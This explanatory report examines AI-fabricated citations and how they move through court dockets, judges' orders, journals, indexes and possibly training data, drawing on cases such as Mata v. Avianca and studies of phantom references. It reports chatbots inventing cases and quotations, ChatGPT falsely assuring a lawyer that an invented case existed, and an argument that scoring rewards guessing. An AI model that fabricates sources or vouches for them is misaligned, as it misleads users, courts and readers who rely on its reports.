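# AI fabrications in court records, scholarship and the web, and their return in training data

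## What AI fabrications are and how they can outlast the moment they were made

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce made-up references, quotations and facts, which researchers usually call hallucinations. Most disappear when the user closes the window. But some reach a court filing, journal article or web page before anyone checks them, and people, databases and later AI systems can then copy them as if they were true. Phantom references, which cite papers or court cases that do not exist, are the easiest to trace because anyone can check whether the cited work exists.

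One such reference came to light in early 2026, when Google Scholar, a search engine for academic writing, notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. Cabanac, who studies how to spot fabricated papers, did not recognize the cited work. Duane, Ashley and Larkin (2026), in *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices*, had tested whether ChatGPT could estimate a dental practice's carbon footprint. Their eleventh reference was a 2021 *Nature* article attributed to Cabanac and two colleagues. *Nature* never published such an article, but a preprint, a paper posted online before any peer review, exists with a similar title. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, report Duane's explanation that ChatGPT had helped to find candidate references and the team had checked them,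 but this one was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" that slipped in during drafting.

By then the invented reference had moved from a chatbot's answer into a manuscript, through peer review into a journal, and into Google Scholar's index. The paper is also in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists that archive among the open collections on which developers frequently train language models. It is unknown whether any web crawler (a program that copies pages in bulk) has copied this reference or any model has been trained on it. Cabanac reported the entry in January on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and in March the journal corrected it to cite the preprint, but any copy made before the correction still cites *Nature*.

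The tenth entry in the same list supports a warning that tools like ChatGPT fabricate sources. The eleventh, cited two sentences later, supports the statement that ChatGPT may overlook less-cited environmental datasets. Judging by its title, the preprint is about dubious writing in scientific papers, so the correction gave readers a real source that probably doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

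### Why a language model invents references

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, and adjust its internal settings until it assigns high probability to the text that comes next. The model becomes very good at producing likely text. References are easy for it to produce because surnames, titles, journals, years and page numbers all follow strict patterns, and a reference can match every pattern even if the paper doesn't exist.

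Naddaf and Quill examine one invented citation, Schleider, Abel and Weisz, 2022, on single-session interventions for mental health, in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378. The article does not exist, but the first author does work on single-session interventions, and the other two have published with that author. The volume fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins the way that journal's DOIs do but leads nowhere. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checking, calls citations like this one "Frankenstein" citations.

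Likely and true come apart where the corpus offers no pattern to learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a version of this. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible falsehoods, that someone has to sort. A language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Then

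err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of falsehoods in the model's output, err_sort is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which should be small after pretraining. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is negligible. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce false ones, at roughly twice the rate of its sorting errors. The proof assumes a corpus with no errors.

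The result matters most for facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone. The page numbers of a rarely cited paper seem to be facts of this kind. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models favor highly cited papers even more than human authors do, which would fit if models remember often-repeated references best. Accuracy also varies between the parts of a reference. In an experiment described in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), several models listed computer-science papers from memory, about 12,000 references per model, and author names were the least accurate field for every model.

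When language models invent people, they tend to reuse the same few names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for biographies of fictional experts, and about two thirds of the 30 answers featured an "Elena Vasquez". When they asked for pairs, 23% of the answers put Vasquez together with a "Marcus Chen". Newer versions repeat the names less (Vasquez was down to 10% of the biographies in Claude Opus 4.7), but the pair now appears on unrelated web pages as volcano experts, clinicians and co-authors.

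None of this forces a finished chatbot to invent answers. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, and developers follow pretraining with a second stage that often aims to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that steer this stage. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. They have not proved this part of their case, which is an argument about incentives, but it fits how chatbots behave. In May 2025 the team asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year, and none of the titles or years was correct. Anyone who had pasted one of those answers into a bibliography would have created a phantom reference. Invented references remain common. *How LLMs Cite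 and Why It Matters* (2026) reports rates from 11.4% to 56.8% across ten models.

### Why web search helps and does not finish the job

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Fetching documents this way is called retrieval, and it helps because the model then has real documents to draw on. But the model usually still writes out the reference itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database can still fabricate or garble details while processing the search results.

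Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tried to open every web address cited by ten search-equipped systems of the 2025 generation. When an address failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They took an archived copy as evidence that the page had once existed, and counted the address as made up if there was no copy from any date. By that definition, the systems made up 3–13% of addresses, depending on the system. The archive has gaps, so some of those pages may have been real. However, for four OpenAI models, none of the failed addresses had an archived copy, and a system copying addresses from search results would be expected to pick up at least a few pages that had since gone offline.

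*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by the librarian Aaron Tay (2025), describes a design in which the model never writes an author or page number itself. The database attaches a code to each passage it returns, the model writes only the code, and an ordinary program checks the code and replaces it with the stored reference. But the method needs a closed, curated collection, so it doesn't work for the open web, and it doesn't stop the model from misdescribing what the passage contains.

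Search also brings in falsehoods already on the web. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a paper that does not exist, it answered that the paper was real and pointed to a page on another journal's site. The page was an article that cited the same nonexistent paper.

### The kinds of fabrication

A single reference list can contain several kinds of faults. In November 2025, the pharmacy journal *DARU* published an article criticizing websites where readers review published papers. According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), five of the article's 17 references do not appear to exist, three more have wrong DOIs or links, and one cites a paper that has since been retracted. One of the five is a supposed 2019 *Nature* article attributed to Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, who did not write it.

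| Kind of fabrication | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A work that does not exist (phantom reference) | Oransky's 2019 *Nature* article | Searching indexes and the journal's own archive |
| A real work with wrong details | A real paper with the wrong authors or a dead DOI | Comparing the entry with the publisher's page |
| A false quotation from a real work | Words in quotation marks that are not on the cited page | Searching the full text of the source |
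| A real work that does not support the claim | A paper on scientific prose, cited for a point about environmental data | Reading the source |
| A false statement with no source | A confident, wrong date of birth | Finding independent evidence |

Misattributed citations, as the term is used here, include both false quotations and sources that do not support the claims they are cited for. The categories are not sharply separated. Cabanac's entry, for example, belongs in the first row or the second, depending on whether one asks about the *Nature* article or the preprint. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. In that analysis, 66 references were total fabrications, and all 100 had several wrong fields. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record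 Requests for Imaginary Journals* reports a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that chatbots also send people looking for whole journals and archives that do not exist, including a "Journal of International Relief".

Looking up a reference settles the first two rows fairly well, but it can err in both directions. A real work may be missing from every database because it is old, local or not in English, which is why *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorts references into existing, fabricated and unresolved. A successful lookup can also mislead. On Zenodo, a research repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records listed as published in two journals that do not exist, with Vasquez as the most frequent author. Every record has a working DOI because Zenodo issues one for anything a user uploads.

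Checking a false quotation requires the full text but little judgment. The errors in the last two rows are much harder to check. Zhao and colleagues call real sources cited for claims they do not make the "more prevalent and harder-to-detect" form of the problem. Their own audit estimates nearly 147,000 hallucinated references in four collections for 2025, but it covers only titles that do not exist, so "more prevalent" relies on other people's work. The claim is still plausible, because someone has to open the source and read it to catch the error. A bare false statement is harder still to check because it cites no source.

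### What makes a record permanent

The record means the documents that people keep for lasting reference: court files and opinions, published papers and their indexes, and archived web pages. Courts and journals preserve them on purpose. A judge reviewing a case needs to see what the parties filed, so a brief full of invented cases normally stays on the docket, the official list of everything filed and decided in the case, alongside any order that punishes the lawyer. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper, which usually stays online, marked as retracted. Other authors may have built on the paper, and their readers need to find out what it contained and why the journal withdrew it. But the false text also remains available to any person or program that misses the notice.

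Copying makes fabrications even harder to remove. Citation indexes, the databases that link papers to the works they cite, read reference lists automatically. When Google Scholar cannot match a reference to any document, Tay explains, it may create a citation-only entry, which has a title and a citation count but no document. This is useful for real works that exist only in print, but it also lets nonexistent works into the index. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references to nonexistent publications that already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. In their own checks, they accepted a title as genuine if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it. That rule is sensible for obscure books, but it also accepts any nonexistent work that has collected enough citations.

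Web archives such as the Wayback Machine also keep dated snapshots of pages, and deleting a false page from a site does not automatically delete its snapshots. A correction may not reach everywhere the original was copied.

### Two ways back into an AI answer

A stored falsehood can reach a later AI answer through retrieval or through training. With retrieval, a chatbot that finds a single article citing a nonexistent source can repeat the citation the same day, as happened to Tay. A correction can take effect just as fast, provided the chatbot's next search fetches the corrected page and not an old copy.

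Training is slower and harder to undo. Many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected at regular intervals. Developers run the raw pages through a curation pipeline, a sequence of filters meant to remove duplicates and junk, and train on what is left. Training on each passage slightly shifts the probabilities of what the model will write later, so there is no stored entry to correct. Fixing the website afterwards does not change a model already trained on it, and the next model may learn from an older crawl that still contains the error.

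Researchers disagree about how often phantom references come back by this second route. Zhao and colleagues write that "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations". They cite research on model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, but no observed case of a model learning a phantom. Tay thinks this is unlikely to happen, because any one false reference makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. The work of Kalai and colleagues lends Tay some support, since models fail to learn references that appear only once, whether true or false, but this does not apply to a phantom that dozens of papers have copied.

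Inventions pass from one model to another when the training text is full of them. Brzozowski and Chung's project began with models that had received extra training on text written by Claude. The models kept mentioning a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" across unrelated subjects because Claude had used that name throughout the training text. That text was a small set in which the name appeared often, which is very different from a single false footnote in Common Crawl.

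A later model that repeats a fabricated reference may not have learned it from the record. Models invent references even when their training text contains no fabricated ones, and two people using the same model can each get the name Elena Vasquez without either having copied the other. Tay proposes checking whether models produce fabricated references known to be old more often than chance would predict, which could show whether they learned the references or reinvented them. As of late 2025, Tay had not seen anyone try this.

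## Invented cases in court files and judges' opinions

Court files show in unusual detail how a phantom reference spreads, because the docket records the date of every step. A party files a brief, a written argument that cites earlier decisions. The court's electronic system adds the brief to the docket, and free public archives copy many of the documents filed there. If the judge repeats the brief's citations in an order, the invented case appears in an official ruling. Publishers then add the ruling to Westlaw and Lexis, the two major American legal research databases. The first invented case to become famous went from a brief to these databases in less than four months.

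### From ChatGPT to Westlaw

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. To save the suit, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz needed court decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline.

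Castel (2023), the judge in the case, reconstructed what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. The research service at Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". His first prompt told it to argue that bankruptcy extends the deadline. Later prompts told it to "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made up cases to fit. Schwartz was not licensed to practice in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the cases it cited.

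Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. That short order, Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, is on a free case-law site. The order lists the invented cases in ordinary citation form, with no sign that anything is wrong with them, because the judge had not yet established that they were fake.

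On April 25 the lawyers filed excerpts from eight supposed decisions, six of which ChatGPT had written. The docket already held references to invented cases, and this filing added invented opinions with the names of real judges on them. A public archive's copy of the entry, *Response in Opposition to Motion* (LoDuca, 2023), lists the first attachment simply as "Exhibit Varghese v. China Southern Airlines".

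*Varghese* was supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, one of the federal appeals courts. The volume and page number given for it belong to a different case. The text starts as a suit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. It cites six decisions that do not exist as cited, and several real ones that do not contain the quoted words or support the point. These citations entered the court file with the fake opinion. Another fake opinion, *Petersen*, cites itself as precedent.

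Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. He had asked it whether *Varghese* was real and got the reply that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and Lexis. On June 22 the judge found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they had stood by the cases after repeated warnings, and fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion, but they never asked to withdraw the original filing.

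The judge attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to the ruling as an appendix, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the appendix as ordinary text and turned its citations into links. The watermark was clear enough to a human reader but evidently had no effect on the import process. For a few days, the fake case could be found in both databases, as ChatGPT had claimed. The publishers then replaced the text with an image of the pages and added disclaimers.

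In the first version of their brief, even the lawyers defending Schwartz's firm listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities, the index of sources a brief relies on. They caught the mistake themselves and corrected it.

### How many invented cases courts have caught

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) identifies a similar ruling from eight days before *Mata*, in a case where a plaintiff without a lawyer submitted a filing with several fake citations. That case appears in a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The database had 116 entries in May 2025, according to the software developer Willison (2025), and 979 in a copy from late January 2026. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026 and reported 2,184 entries as of October 10, of which 1,492 came from the United States.

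People who represent themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries grew from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Pfefferkorn (2025) analyzed 114 cases involving lawyers up to October 2025 in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found that half of the firms were lawyers working alone and another 40% had 2–25 lawyers. Small practices also dominate the American legal profession, so these shares alone do not show that their lawyers are more careless. But Schwartz's limited subscription suggests one way they could be more exposed.

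*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) gives a separate count for Canada, based on a search of public decisions from January 2024 to March 10, 2026 for statements that a judge could not verify a citation. The search found at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals. Self-represented litigants had submitted them in 87 of the decisions. Macintosh Zheng is developing a tool that checks legal citations, and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the method is simple enough for others to repeat.

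An invented case enters these figures only if somebody looks it up, the judge mentions the problem in writing, the decision becomes public and the person compiling the list finds it. Some cases are missed at each step. In 54 of the Canadian decisions, the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them. Charlotin describes a Kansas case, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, in which the court gave a warning but did not determine whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin's own checking software found at least two hallucinations in the brief.

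The figures also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people now write with AI. The rise since 2024 probably comes from a combination of more chatbot use, more suspicious judges and more thorough collecting. Charlotin includes any decision that discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material, whether or not the court punished anyone. The entries also include a few decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

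### When judges sign invented cases

In many American state courts, the judge asks one side's lawyer to draft an order and then signs it. Two nonexistent cases seem to have entered a Georgia divorce this way. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), Nimat Shahid wanted to reopen the case. Her husband had announced the suit by public notice, and she argued that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request in a filing that cited the two cases. The trial court refused the request in an order that cited the same cases and named Lynch as the person who had prepared it.

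Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Lynch's answering brief did not address the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. Lynch cited one of the invented cases to support a demand that Shahid pay the husband's legal costs. In June 2025 the appeals court vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow, but made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order. *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, says this was the first time its author had seen a court note such a citation in a judge's order.

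Within a year, Georgia's appellate courts found two more trial court orders that cited nonexistent cases. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder, had asked for a new trial. Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, writes that the prosecutor's brief cited nonexistent cases and that the trial court then denied the request in an order that the same prosecutor had largely written. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court vacated that order in May 2026 and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In June the court of appeals found at least one hallucinated case in another order drafted by a lawyer, in a suit against a school district. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the court of appeals as calling the trial court's failure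 to spot any of the errors "regrettable".

In a California case, a mother seeking a restraining order on behalf of her son warned the trial judge, through her lawyer, that the father's brief contained fictitious case law. The judge's ruling still relied on a nonexistent case, and the state Court of Appeal reversed it in May 2026.

Another California case began on Reddit. Leslie Munoz and a former partner were fighting over their dog, Kyra, and Munoz gave the court an article about pet custody by a blogger called "Sassafras Patterdale". The article cited a supposed 1984 decision of the state's supreme court, *Marriage of Twigg*. According to Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers Who Never Checked*, Munoz's lawyer cited *Twigg*, and a later brief added a decision date and further volume numbers that were not in the article. Nobody explained where those had come from.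 The opposing lawyer then drafted the court's order refusing his own client's request to share the dog. The draft contained fabricated citations, and the court signed it. *Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) is named for the way a fake case gains legitimacy by passing through real legal documents.

In the summer of 2025, errors in two federal rulings came from the judges' staff. On June 30 Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, allowed a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix to go ahead. Three weeks later the defense lawyers wrote to list the opinion's errors, which Grassley (2025) summarizes. The opinion attributed two quotations to their clients that nobody had accused them of saying, attributed others to decisions that do not contain them, and said judges had let suits proceed when they had dismissed them. Neals (2025) explains that a law student working as an intern had used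 ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual review.

Shareholders suing Outlook Therapeutics had meanwhile cited the opinion to support their own case, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (2025). The defense objected that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", and the shareholders stopped relying on it.

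On July 20 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the state's lawyers found references in the order to parties and allegations that were not in the suit, nonexistent declarations by four people, and wording that was not in the law. Wingate (2025) writes that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that here, too, an unreviewed draft had gone out.

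Most of the errors in these two rulings were false quotations and false facts, so looking up case names would not have exposed them. Well-resourced opponents found them by reading closely. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, said in a speech that the truth might never have come out if the losing side had been poor or had no lawyer. The speech appears in the committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*.

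### Deleting a bad order or keeping the docket complete

Both judges took their original rulings off the public docket on July 23, 2025. Neals did not want people, especially those without lawyers, to rely on a flawed draft or cite it in later cases. Wingate gave the same reason. The Outlook suit had shown that this could happen.

Mississippi's attorney general asked Wingate to restore the original. News reports had already repeated its false passages, and the state argued that the confusion would be hard to clear up without it. Grassley wrote to both judges in October, asking why they had removed the rulings and whether they would restore them "to preserve a transparent history". Wingate refused, and Neals defended the removal without offering to reverse it. Both said the court clerk's office was keeping a copy, as the rules on retaining records require.

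Grassley also complained that Neals's corrected opinion, issued in August, did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote that does mention it, but the footnote says only that the court had issued a "preliminary draft" by mistake, so a reader would not learn that the draft contained invented quotations.

The deleted texts remained in the case files. The CorMedix defense lawyers had attached the whole opinion to their letter, and Wingate's order is an exhibit to a later motion, but someone looking for the judge's original wording has to guess that it might be there. The judges also could not delete news reports or any private copies. Deletion therefore protected less than the judges hoped, and it made it harder to trace a false passage to its source and see that the judge had withdrawn it.

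Courts could instead leave the ruling in place with a prominent notice of withdrawal, as journals do with retracted papers. Grassley asked Neals why the new opinion was not marked "CORRECTED", and Wingate, asked a similar question, said that no policy on such marks applied. A notice would serve both purposes better than deletion, although it would not help with copies that omit the notice.

### What sanctions, rules and warnings achieve

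Sanctions punish the person who filed the document but don't remove it from the court file. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill AI counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a monetary penalty or an award of costs. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000. Yet the number of lawyers caught has grown every year. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) writes for the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that the problem "is getting worse—not better".

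That does not prove that sanctions deter no one, because the number of AI-assisted briefs has probably grown too. But sanctions can hardly deter someone who has never heard that chatbots invent cases, and most of the people caught are not lawyers. Sanctions may do more to encourage honesty afterwards. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations, and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Deleting the invented cases is not enough to correct a brief. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Vaquill AI reports, a federal court in Oregon called it a cover-up when a party did this but kept the statements of law that the cases had supported.

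A judge can also strike a filing, so that the court disregards it. This protects the decision in that case, but the docket will normally still list the document. Striking also seems to be uncommon. Of the 50 entries in Charlotin's database dated January 13–26, 2026, 18 record a warning and only three a struck brief or argument. A court can also throw out a whole appeal, which can harm the client because of the lawyer's mistake. *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs* (Berg, 2026) reports that the Alabama Supreme Court did this because of briefs with inaccurate citations that the court blamed on AI.

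Vacating an order does the most for the person the order harmed, as when Shahid got a new hearing. But someone has to notice the fake case and appeal in time. In the dispute over the dog, *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz*, the California Court of Appeal agreed that the lower court had been wrong to rely on fictitious cases but left the order standing. The man who appealed had lost the right to challenge the error because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

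Verification rules aim to stop invented cases before anyone files them. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *Representations by Signers of Filings*, announced that everyone who signs a Florida court document now vouches that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on June 15 and covers people without lawyers. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The rule replaced a patchwork of local orders on disclosing the use of AI, and Florida's courts may no longer impose such requirements. This makes sense, since a fake case does the same damage whether a person or an AI invented it. Signers vouch for the grounds of a document only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on citations is stricter and has no such qualification.

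Other courts doubt that they need new rules. The Fifth Circuit considered making lawyers and self-represented litigants certify either that they had not used AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea because existing rules require accurate filings. Ontario requires parties to certify that their cases are authentic, but Macintosh Zheng objects that people who do not know that chatbots invent cases will sign in good faith. A certificate helps only if it prompts someone to look the cases up. None of these courts has published figures showing whether its rule reduced the number of invented cases, and Florida's has been in force for less than six months.

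Some newer measures apply to the orders themselves. A judge in Fulton County, Georgia, now requires lawyers to certify the citations in the draft orders they submit, as well as in their briefs (Emadi, 2026, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*). The fake cases in the *Shahid* order came from a draft of this kind. Wingate has a second law clerk review every draft, with a printout of each cited case attached. This could expose false quotations as well as invented cases, if the clerk reads the printouts. But Wingate and Neals already had review procedures in 2025, and the faulty drafts went out without passing through them.

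When a published court opinion contains invented citations, Westlaw and Lexis try to limit the damage by putting a warning at the top and removing the links, but they leave the citations in the text. On June 5, 2026, UNC Law Library counted the decisions that carried these warnings. It also gives figures from Charlotin's database for the start of that month.

| American decisions, early June 2026 | Federal | State | Total |
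|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis, with warning | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw, with warning | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three sources define their cases differently, and nobody has matched the cases across them one by one. The federal numbers are still close, but Westlaw's state figure is less than half of Charlotin's, possibly because many state trial court rulings never appear in the commercial databases.

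An invented case often has the volume and page number of a real one, and Westlaw and Lexis have both sometimes linked the fake name to the real case. Lexis is introducing a system to prevent this, which will also show readers whether a case, a quotation or a holding is fictional. Westlaw's notice attributes the citations to AI use by "a party or counsel" and not to the court, which would be wrong for a ruling like Neals's. A warning can appear only after a judge or editor has recognized the fabrication.

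### Whether invented cases become law

*Varghese* is an obvious case to check for signs that invented cases are becoming accepted precedent. UNC Law Library found that by June 2026 other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Lexis, or 265 according to Westlaw. Only one other court, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, had cited *Varghese*, and it did so as an example of a fake.

This is encouraging, but *Varghese* is an easy test because it is probably the best-known fake case in American law, and any lawyer who relied on it would risk being caught at once. A harder test would search later briefs and orders for obscure fake cases from the same years.

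There are more limited counter-examples. The fake cases in *Shahid* and *Payne* moved from a lawyer's brief into a judge's order within the same lawsuit. *Twigg* went from a blogger's article to a signed order. CorMedix comes closest to spreading as law, since lawyers in a separate suit cited a ruling that contained invented quotations within weeks of its release. The spread ended when their opponents read the ruling carefully. None of these examples shows a court in an unrelated case adopting an invented decision as precedent.

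This is partly because a trial court's order does not bind other courts, so later judges have little reason to cite it. Each side also has a strong motive to check the other's sources, and looking up a case takes a minute or two. These protections are weakest when neither side can afford a lawyer, or when both sides' lawyers rely on the same fake, as in the dispute over the dog.

They also work less well for misattributed citations, because the cited case is real. Elrod observes that the problem now often takes this form. The Fifth Circuit showed what Hersh had done by printing all 16 fabricated quotations in a table, most of them beside the name and page number of a real decision. Anyone checking whether a court ever wrote one of those sentences can now find it in a federal appeals court's opinion, and has to read the text around the table to learn that it is fabricated.

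## How phantom references get into published research

In court, each side gains by exposing a fake case in the other's brief, but a research paper has no such opponent. Editors and reviewers mostly judge the methods and the argument, and can easily miss one false entry in a list of fifty references. Several teams have measured how often this happens, and their results differ widely, partly because they count different things.

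### How a false reference enters a manuscript

In September 2025, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on the aging brain. Its two authors had collected PubMed IDs, which identify records in the main index of biomedical papers, and had Microsoft's Copilot turn them into formatted references, which they did not check. The Chinese science writers 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, report that most of the commentary's dozen or more references match nothing in public databases. The journal retracted it in July 2026. Copilot evidently made up plausible references instead of looking up the IDs, so the authors may have chosen real papers that Copilot replaced with phantom ones.

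Other phantom references get in while an author is looking for sources. 李 and 梅 also describe a paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* whose only author, an American high school student, had used AI to find and understand the literature. The journal retracted it in May 2026 and said there were signs that someone had manipulated the peer review, but gave no details.

Even researchers who know about phantom references can miss them. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot he used to polish a commentary had added a false reference. He missed it despite checking the list specifically for hallucinations, but the journal's editor caught it. Many authors check less than Topaz did. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in *GhostCite* (2026), in which 41.5% copied entries in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists, without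 checking them.

### Estimating phantoms from the rise in unmatched references

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onward. The papers came from three preprint servers and a random tenth of recent journal articles in PubMed Central. They searched for each cited title in two large open databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. For the rest, they used a language model to filter out news articles and other nonacademic sources, and to re-extract titles that had been garbled. That left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

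Some real works fail all these searches, and they did so before chatbots existed, at a fairly steady rate. The team therefore treats the earlier rate as ordinary error and counts only the excess. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, give the estimator, which in slightly simplified notation is:

U = α + ε_t + γ_j + η

N_t = R_t · ε_t

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched. α is a constant, γ_j adjusts for journals and other venues whose works are always harder to match, and η is random error. ε_t is the rise in the unmatched rate between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and month t. The estimated number of phantoms, N_t, is ε_t multiplied by R_t, the number of references in that month.

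Suppose one month's papers contain 1,000,000 references, and 6,900 of them (0.69%) are unmatched, up from 0.30% in November 2022. If the mix of venues has stayed the same, ε_t is 0.39 percentage points and N_t is 3,900. The other 3,000 count as ordinary failures. The method gives the total number of phantoms but doesn't identify which of the 6,900 references they are.

| Collection | Main subjects | Phantom share of references, August 2025 | Estimated phantoms that month |
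|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Life sciences | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine (journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central count must have been scaled up to the whole collection, because at that rate a one-in-ten sample would contain only about a tenth as many phantoms. The data end in August, so the team fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to forecast September through December. This gave 146,932 phantoms for 2025 across the four collections.

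Many of the team's choices lower the estimate. The team left out references without a title (18.2% of the total), ignored small differences in wording, and accepted a title if at least three entries in Google Scholar mentioned it. The main risk of overestimating is that something besides chatbots made references harder to match after 2022.

The team tested this by having eight students search by hand, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. In the example above, the method would predict that about 57% of the unmatched references don't exist. The shares of nonexistent references the students found were broadly in line with the method's predictions. Phantoms were also more common in arXiv papers whose abstracts looked machine-written, which fits the idea that chatbots caused most of the rise.

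### Checking references one at a time

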